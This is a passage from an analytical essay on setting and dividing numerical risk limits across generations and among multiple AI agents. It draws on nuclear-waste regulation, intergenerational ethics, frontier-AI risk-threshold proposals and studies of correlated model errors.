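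A simple expected-value calculation can also produce limits this small, without Tonn's criteria. If extinction would prevent 10²⁰ future lives, and an act may prevent at most one life in expectation, then its probability of causing extinction can be at most 10⁻²⁰. With 10¹⁰ future lives, the limit is 10⁻¹⁰. The limit therefore depends almost entirely on how many people could live, which nobody knows, and on the assumption that their absence would be a loss.

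Tonn's limit of 10⁻²⁰ is impossible to meet if it applies to total risk. Humans have survived for roughly 300,000 years, which, by the 3/n rule from the discussion of testing, is compatible with a natural extinction risk of up to 1 in 100,000 per year. The true figure may be far lower, and nobody would be around to observe an extinction. But even a natural risk of one in a billion per year would be 100 billion times Tonn's limit, so natural risk alone would exceed it, whether the limit covers a single year or all of the future.

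Tonn's figure of 10⁻²⁰ could still apply to the risk that a particular decision adds. In practice, this would amount to zero tolerance and forbid nearly every important decision, because nobody can show that a new vaccine, reactor or trade route adds less than that to the probability of extinction. The figure makes more sense as a measure of how much would be lost than as a condition that an AI system could check.

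### Added risk, and the risk of waiting

An agent can often meet a limit on the risk it adds but not a limit on total risk. Suppose that drought and disease alone give a coastal town a 3 per cent probability of falling below the decent minimum. No fishing policy can bring the total below 2 per cent unless it also protects the town from drought and disease, but a policy can easily add less than 2 percentage points. The limit on added risk has to be in percentage points, because the harm from a relative increase depends on the original risk. Koessler and colleagues note that a 5 per cent increase in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent increase in deaths from shark attacks.

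Limiting the risk that an AI system adds also requires choosing a baseline to measure it against. If several companies are about to release similar systems, each can argue that its own release adds almost no risk, because a competitor's system would make the same attacks possible. Each may be right about its own release even though the releases together create a serious danger. Koessler and colleagues warn that counting competitors' expected systems in the baseline could lead every company to behave recklessly because it expects the others to. But if the baseline leaves those systems out, a company may hold back a system without making anybody safer.

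The baseline matters even more when waiting is dangerous. By 1985 most spent fuel from US power plants was stored at the reactors, and much of the military's waste was liquid. If EPA had set a limit that no repository could meet, this waste would have stayed near the surface, where its safety would have depended on people guarding and maintaining it. EPA did not trust such arrangements for long, and under its rule nobody may assume that guards or maintenance will contribute to a repository's safety for more than 100 years after disposal.

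A plan could be permitted if its risk is below either the limit or the risk of waiting. A poor repository would then be acceptable if it were safer than the tanks. The comparison should assume the best care the government could provide for the tanks, even if it has not provided it. Otherwise, a government could loosen its own standard by letting its tanks rust, which would make waiting more dangerous and a worse repository acceptable.

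### What a number means when nobody can check it

A limit much smaller than the model's error guarantees little, as the discussion of faulty models showed. EPA acknowledged this problem in the waste rule, writing that proof of a repository's future performance is "not to be had in the ordinary sense of the word" and requiring only a reasonable expectation based on the evidence.

Under guidance in the Code of Federal Regulations, analysts need not consider kinds of events with less than 1 chance in 10,000 of occurring over 10,000 years. The limit on the probability of a very large release is 1 in 1,000, only ten times as high. If analysts omitted a dozen kinds of events, each with a probability just under 1 in 10,000 and each able to cause a very large release, the combined probability of the omitted events could exceed that limit.

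For uncertain quantities, such as how fast water moves through rock, the analysts run the calculation many times with different values. The Code of Federal Regulations requires applicants to show with 95 per cent statistical confidence that the average result meets the limits. Applicants also need enough runs to have a 95 per cent chance that the highest result lies above the 99th percentile. If the runs are independent, that takes 299 runs, because 0.99 to the power 299 is just under 0.05. This is a sensible safeguard against unlucky sampling. But a repository can pass on average even if it would break the limit for some plausible values, and analysts cannot discover that the model is wrong by running it more times.

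Engineers can use a very small probability limit even if they can't test it directly. Confirming aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour would take 3 billion flight-hours without a failure, or 60 years at 50 million hours a year. A manufacturer can instead measure how often each part fails and add backups until the calculated risk is low enough. If three independent systems each fail once in 1,000 hours, the probability that all three fail in the same hour is one in a billion. The manufacturer can use the limit to decide how many backups to install, and later use accident records to check whether assuming independence was reasonable. A repository's designers can also compare designs with such calculations, but they will never have accident records to check their assumptions against.

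### Should there be a fixed threshold at all?

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to search for the right number. *The Threshold Problem in Intergenerational Justice* (Hendlin, 2014) criticises theories that define in advance how much each generation must leave to the next. Hendlin argues that nobody can know what later people will need or be able to use. Ecosystems can absorb damage for a long time and then change abruptly, as when forest turns into savanna. A generation that aims for exactly the minimum has no reserve for such surprises, so a single error can leave its successors with too little.

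He supports this with an example of successive generations. The second is glad to have inherited better technology in return for a somewhat poorer environment, and makes the same trade on behalf of the third. After several such trades, the environment is so damaged that the technology no longer works as intended, and one generation passes on a disaster even though it and all the generations before it followed the principle.

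Hendlin also uses the example of fisheries, where managers have often aimed for the maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch that a stock can replace. He points out that this requires exact knowledge of the stock, which managers don't have, and encourages them to fish right up to the limit. He sees the same overconfidence in the 2 °C target. Extra reserves would help, but he thinks they would not solve the problem, because circumstances can change in ways that no reserve covers. He would rather have each generation reduce the harms it is causing now, starting with the most threatening, and revise its idea of justice as it learns more. He sees the justice of a policy as a matter of degree, with no threshold at which a generation has done enough.

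Chance constraints avoid part of this criticism, because Hendlin objects to a fixed inheritance, whereas a chance constraint requires a reserve in the form of a safety margin. But the size of that reserve depends on the same uncertain knowledge that he distrusts, so it would not account for a tipping point missing from the model.

Hendlin has a harder time explaining how far each generation must go to reduce harm. People alive now can always reduce some harm a little further, and without a threshold they can't tell a reasonable sacrifice from an unreasonable one. One of his own guidelines is to use renewable resources no faster than nature replaces them, and he concedes that such guidelines are still thresholds. This one has the same defect he finds in the maximum sustainable yield, since a fishery manager has to know how fast the fish reproduce to follow it.

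Hendlin's demand for revision is easier to accept, although it carries a risk. If anybody may change a limit at any time, each generation will be tempted to relax it when it becomes expensive. EPA fixed the numbers but also set a minimum procedure that a later administrator must follow to change them. It added requirements that do not depend on predicted probabilities. A repository must have several different kinds of barriers, permanent markers must warn people about the waste, and later generations must be able to remove most of the waste for a reasonable time. EPA called these requirements just as important as the numerical limits. They are close to what Hendlin wants, and they work alongside a threshold.

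### Numerical limits for AI

Koessler and colleagues ask whether companies that develop the most capable AI systems should adopt limits of this kind. They distinguish capability thresholds from risk thresholds. Under a capability threshold, a company must add safeguards once a system has a specified ability, such as giving useful instructions for making a biological weapon. A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of the harm itself. It might prohibit releasing a system if doing so would raise the probability that criminals acquire such a weapon by more than 0.01 percentage points.

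Their main argument for risk thresholds is that these limit harm, which is what society cares about. Harm depends partly on who can misuse an AI's abilities, so an alarming ability may do little damage and a modest one may be dangerous. A common measure such as expected deaths would also let a company compare cyberattacks with biological weapons and spend its safety budget where it helps most. If the company has to state the limit beforehand, it can't decide that a risk is acceptable after seeing the estimate. A risk threshold also leaves engineers free to find better safeguards, whereas a rule that prescribes particular ones may soon be out of date.

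The strongest objection to setting a limit is that nobody can estimate these risks reliably. There are few past incidents to learn from, and developers do not fully understand why their systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also divided between companies, which know what their systems can do, and governments, which know more about who might attack. A strict limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest that separate assessors could estimate each step towards an attack, so that no one assessor controls the result. They add that general-purpose systems have too many uses for anyone to foresee all the consequences, and that any limit involves contested judgements about the value of lives, including future ones.

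They conclude that companies should use risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company accepts a 0.1 per cent yearly probability of a successful attack. It expects two attempts a year, a 5 per cent chance that an attacker gets past its safeguards, and a 1 per cent chance that an attacker who gets past them succeeds with the system's help. The product is 0.1 per cent. If a new version doubles that chance of success, it reaches the capability threshold, and the company must halve the chance that an attacker gets past its safeguards.

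For now, Koessler and colleagues want such estimates to inform decisions without determining them. A company could exceed its risk threshold and go ahead anyway, perhaps after notifying its board or a regulator, so the threshold is weaker than a chance constraint. They also think regulators should ideally set the limits, because companies do not bear most of the harm.

The comparison with older industries remains controversial. The OECD blog post *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, which shares its title with Koessler and colleagues' paper, describes a workshop with nuclear and aviation experts at the 2025 AI Action Summit. Some participants doubted that anyone could set similar limits for AI systems, which are new, constantly changing and usable for almost anything. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss limits for it. Participants also cautioned that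 a precise probability can hide the value judgements behind it.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers model how a danger could lead to actual harm, that independent experts check the models, and that regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they studied, from nuclear power to finance, combine limits on probability with firm guarantees against certain unacceptable events. Developers cannot easily give such guarantees for current AI systems, because the systems' inner workings result from training rather than part-by-part design. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into systems whose safety people can verify. They leave the acceptable level of risk to policymakers.

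According to Koessler and colleagues, AI companies in 2024 did not appear to have clear limits on the probability and severity of harm they would accept. At a summit in Seoul that year, sixteen companies promised to define the point at which severe risks become intolerable, but the agreement let them define it in terms of capabilities. Proposals from 2025 recommend separate thresholds for dangers such as cyberattacks and deception, and accept imperfect thresholds while data are scarce. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) still lists how to determine acceptable risk as an unresolved problem. This suggests that no numerical limit had become standard by February 2026, although a developer or regulator may have adopted one.

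The limits under discussion would also do little for people not yet born. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a limit might count only harm within 12 months, which would fit companies' yearly planning, but acknowledge that a biological weapon could take longer to develop. They also consider counting only direct effects. Under a 12-month limit, a fishing policy that causes the fish stock to collapse after 60 years could pass 59 yearly checks and fail the next one, when it would be too late to rebuild the stock.

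## How should the permitted risk be divided among generations and agents?

Suppose each generation may run a 1 per cent risk of pushing people below the decent minimum. If the risks are independent, the probability of at least one violation over 100 generations is

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 0.63 .$$

If each generation runs a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe, the cumulative risk reaches 50 per cent after 69 generations, or about 1,700 years, and approaches certainty as the future gets longer. *Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008) applies this reasoning to anything somebody might want to preserve, from computer files to a civilisation. With a constant yearly risk, however small, the chance of lasting for ever is zero, so the risk has to keep falling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a political version of the problem, which Stephen Gardiner calls the "tyranny of the contemporary".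 Each generation pursues modest benefits for itself, and the harms build up for later generations.

A constant 1 per cent limit on each generation's risk gives no lasting protection against permanent harms. If a violation is a collapse that ruins every later generation, the risks accumulate, and the hundredth generation has a 63 per cent chance of living below the minimum. If it is a famine from which the next generation recovers, every generation still has a 99 per cent chance of escaping famine, however many came before.

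### Shares that shrink for ever

A fixed total for all time has to give later generations smaller and smaller shares. In the simplest schedule, each generation receives half the share of the one before:

$$\varepsilon_i=\frac{\varepsilon}{2^{i}}, \qquad \varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2+\varepsilon_3+\dots=\varepsilon .$$

With a total of 2 per cent, the first generation may run a risk of 1 per cent, the second 0.5 per cent and the third 0.25 per cent. The first generation takes half of all the risk ever permitted, and the twentieth takes about a millionth. Slower schedules are possible:

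| Division of a 2% total | 1st generation | 20th generation | 200th generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each share is half the one before | 1 in 100 | 1 in 52 million | practically zero |
| Shares fall with the square of the generation's number | 1 in 82 | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 3.3 million |
| Each share is 1% smaller than the one before | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 6,100 | 1 in 37,000 |
| Equal shares for 100 generations | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | none |

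The halving schedule treats generations equally in one respect, because each may use the same fraction of the budget it inherits. But each generation also gets as much as all later generations combined, only because it was born earlier. If the fishery's risk could never fall below one in a million per generation, no generation from the fifteenth on could meet the schedule. Slower schedules postpone this problem but can't remove it. With a 2 per cent total, at most 100 generations can have a share of 0.02 per cent or more.

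A falling schedule is easier to defend if later generations can meet it without greater sacrifices. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models AI development this way, with safety research adding to a stock of knowledge that reduces all later risk. Knowledge is measured so that adding log 2 to the stock halves every later hazard. If each generation added that much, risk would halve from one generation to the next, matching the halving schedule. The first generation would then have a larger share because it knew less, but it would have to fund the research that makes the smaller shares achievable.

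Eubanks offers a more concrete method, which is to keep adding independent copies of whatever has to survive. Suppose a region depends on food reserves, each with a 10 per cent chance of failing in any generation, and people go hungry only if all of them fail. The first generation has two reserves, and every later generation repairs the failed ones and adds another. The probability that all reserves ever fail together is

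$$1-(0.99\times 0.999\times 0.9999\times\dots)\approx 1.1\% ,$$

which is within a 2 per cent total for all time. The calculation requires independent failures. If one disaster could destroy every reserve with a probability of just 0.01 per cent per generation, a violation would again be certain in the long run, although it would take roughly 7,000 generations for its probability to reach one half.

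### Imposing a risk and bearing it

These schedules limit the risk that a generation imposes, but the people who bear that risk usually live later. Let r_ij be the probability that generation i's choices push generation j below the minimum. When the risks are small, generation i imposes a total of about

$$\sum_{j} r_{ij}, \qquad\text{while generation } j \text{ bears about}\qquad \sum_{i} r_{ij} .$$

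Equal permission to impose risk can lead to very unequal burdens. If each generation buries waste that gives every later generation a 0.01 per cent risk, the second generation bears 0.01 per cent and the hundredth bears about 1 per cent.

The halving schedule has the opposite effect if each generation's fishing endangers only the next one. The second generation then bears a risk of 1 per cent, and the twenty-first bears 1 in 52 million. Late generations have to be extremely careful, but they also bear very little risk. Only the first generation clearly gains, because it may impose the largest risk and bears none from earlier ones. This is a reason to prefer a schedule that starts low and falls slowly.

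Over an unlimited future, a fixed total of permitted risk cannot be divided equally among generations unless each is permitted none, because equal risks of any positive size eventually add up to more than the total. Designers therefore have to decide whether preventing any violation from ever happening matters more than giving each generation the same protection. For a recoverable famine, equal protection seems better, since a fixed total makes people accept stricter limits merely because many others will live after them.

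### Equal shares, need and savings

Dividing the permitted risk equally over a finite period gives equal shares only to the generations that the designers include. If a total risk of 2 per cent is divided among 100 generations, each may impose a risk of 0.02 per cent, and the 101st may impose none. If it is divided among eight, each may impose 0.25 per cent. Each generation's share therefore depends heavily on the length of the period, which often has no moral basis.

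Equal shares can also be needlessly cautious, as Ono and colleagues found when planning a single flight. In *Risk-Bounded Multi-Agent Visual Navigation via Iterative Risk Allocation*, Parimi and Williams (2025) divide a risk budget by need among robots with different goals. During a rescue, one robot may have to enter a dangerous area while the others stay where it is safe, so equal limits could make the mission impossible. One version of their planner moves spare risk from robots that don't need it to those that do. Another sets the same penalty per unit of risk for every robot, and each robot weighs a shorter route against that penalty.

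Under a common price on risk, each party gives up the same amount for its last unit of safety. A poor generation that could reduce its risk only by going hungry would therefore get a larger share of the permitted risk. This seems fair if the poverty is bad luck, but a generation that became poor by letting its boats and food stores decay would also get a larger share. People who do not yet exist can't bid for risk or refuse to bear it, so people alive now would have to set the price for them.

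Letting generations save unused shares of the permitted risk makes their opportunities more equal, because a generation that faces an emergency can use the risk its predecessors did not take. But if the second generation uses what the first saved, the third may bear the danger, and it would be safer if unused shares expired. Borrowing from later generations' shares is worse, because those generations can neither refuse nor demand repayment.

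Generations that set their own shares may take too much risk or too little. Pitsuwan (2022), in *Intergenerational experimentation and catastrophic risk*, studies a game in which each generation can experiment with a technology that benefits it but may cause a temporary catastrophe. The game has many equilibria. In some, generations experiment more than is socially best, and in others they experiment less. Effects on other generations' payoffs encourage each generation to experiment pre-emptively, while the information from experiments makes generations more cautious.

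### Should later violations count for less?

Designers could keep a constant limit for every generation by discounting later violations. With a weight β per generation, the limit becomes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\beta^{\,i-1}\,\mathbb{P}(V_i)\le\varepsilon .$$

If β is one half, a 1 per cent risk for every generation has a discounted total of exactly 2 per cent. This meets the budget, but if the risks are independent, a violation is still certain to happen eventually, because the formula reduces only the weight of later risks, whereas the halving schedule reduces the risks themselves. Over generations of 25 years, a β of one half corresponds to a discount rate of about 2.8 per cent a year, which many economists would find unremarkable. When such a rate expresses pure time preference, using it means giving people's hunger less weight because they live later.

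A small discount rate can instead reflect the chance that later generations will not exist, without treating anybody's hunger as less important. If humanity has a 0.1 per cent chance of ending each year, the weight of a violation halves in about 690 years, compared with 25 years at the higher rate. But if the designers' model already includes extinction, applying this discount would count it twice, because P(V_i) is already lower for generations that may never live.

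With the same extinction risk, a constant 1 per cent risk of violation in each generation that exists gives a total probability of violation of about 29 per cent. In the remaining cases, humanity ends before a violation occurs. A constant limit of about 0.05 per cent per generation would keep the total at 2 per cent for all time. These totals stay this low only because extinction ends the risk of hunger, so this method needs the separate limit on extinction described earlier.

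The extinction rate may also depend on the policy. In *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change*, Méjean, Pottier and colleagues (2020) argue that the most relevant choice in climate policy may be between present consumption and the existence of future generations. A planner who treats the extinction rate as a fixed discount would miss this choice. If the planner instead raised the discount whenever a policy made extinction more likely, that policy would reduce the weight given to the people it endangers.

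### Inequality that no division removes

Risk can make some inequality between generations unavoidable, however carefully designers divide the permitted risk. *The Ethics of Intergenerational Risk* (Piacquadio, 2015) attributes this to people learning only gradually what will happen. Early generations have to act before they know which shocks will come later.

Suppose two generations share 100 units of food. Whatever the first leaves will grow by half or shrink by half, with equal probability. If people knew the result beforehand, they could give each generation 60 units in the good case and 33 in the bad one. Without knowing, the first generation might eat 50 units, which would leave the second with either 75 or 25. Every other choice also leaves the generations unequal in at least one case, unless somebody wastes food. Early information is therefore valuable for fairness under Piacquadio's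 criterion, because it allows more equal treatment.

His rule for choosing a fair reference point makes the amount the first generation eats as desirable as the gamble it leaves to the second. If society is indifferent to risk, the first generation eats 50 units. If society has a common form of risk aversion, based on the logarithm of the amount, the first generation eats about 46 and the second gets either 80 or 27.

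Piacquadio then weights each generation by its expected level at this reference point. The second generation's expected level is 53.6 and the first's is 46.4, so the second counts about 1.16 times as much. A probability of extinction lowers the second generation's weight, but in this example that weight falls below the first's only if the probability is above about 13 per cent. Discounting only for extinction omits the extra weight that unavoidable uncertainty can give to later people. Piacquadio's criterion ranks distributions of well-being and does not set risk limits, but it gives designers a reason to start with small shares of the permitted risk and leave a margin for those who will face the shocks.

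### When every agent stays within its limit

Risk also adds up when many AI agents work at the same time. Suppose ten agents each manage one part of a coast, and each has a 1 per cent chance of failing.

| Event | Independent failures | All fail together or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| At least one system fails | 9.6% | 1% |
| All ten systems fail | 1 in 10²⁰ | 1% |

For n agents that each fail with probability p, the probability of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ if failures are independent and p if they always coincide. It can be as high as np if no two agents ever fail together (or 1, if np exceeds 1). If one ruined town counts as a violation, correlation makes a violation less likely but ruins more towns when one occurs. If towns can feed one another, so that people go hungry only when all ten systems fail, correlation removes nearly all the protection that having ten systems provides.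 With independent failures, ten such systems would meet Tonn's limit for extinction, but a shared flaw with a probability of 0.1 per cent would make a joint failure 10¹⁷ times as likely.

Copies of one model share its flaws, and using models from different companies may help less than one would expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. This figure doesn't measure how often both models were wrong. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

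*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports more direct evidence from Nogueira and colleagues, who tested programs written by twelve models. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would if their failures were independent, and a majority vote among five of them improved reliability by less than half as much as expected. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that the estimated excess agreement can almost disappear when analysts choose a different baseline for independence or compare other models and questions. A designer who needs a guarantee should therefore calculate both columns of the table and plan for the worse one.

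### Who keeps the common account?

In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) simulated a company with 50 purchasing agents. Each could place orders of up to $50,000, and the company could tolerate $250,000 of possible loss in total. When a price alert gave all the agents a reason to buy at once, every purchase passed its own check, but the total exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times the limit. The total stayed within the limit with 10 agents but reached 48 times the limit with 1,000.

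A shared account solved the problem in the main simulation. Before each purchase, a central program estimated the loss that would remain after any refund, added it to the total and refused the purchase if it would break the limit. Stopping the agents only after losses had reached the limit worked less well. With this method, a delay in reporting let the total reach 2.2 times the limit. However, the shared account allowed only 14 per cent of the purchases in the sudden rush.

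The account also failed when its estimates assumed independence. If the event that triggered the rush also cut the recoverable share from 75 to 25 per cent, losses exceeded the limit in 59 per cent of runs, but the account showed no problem. *CENTRY* (2026) bounds a system's total risk by the sum of its parts' budgets plus a term for their interactions, and warns that designers may have to estimate this term instead of assuming it is small.

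Whoever keeps the account has to see every agent's planned actions, estimate their risks independently of the agents, and be able to refuse an action even if it satisfies the agent's own limit. A company can do this for its own agents. If several companies' systems fish the same stock, only a regulator or a joint body could do it, and each company would have to disclose its plans.

When the risk budget is divided among generations, its keeper would also have to outlast the people who appointed it. One of the independent offices for future generations mentioned earlier might take on the task. It could publish how much of the budget each generation has used and make it harder for the next one to reset the count to zero. But people alive at the time would still staff and fund the office and could change its rules without the consent of the future people who bear the risk.
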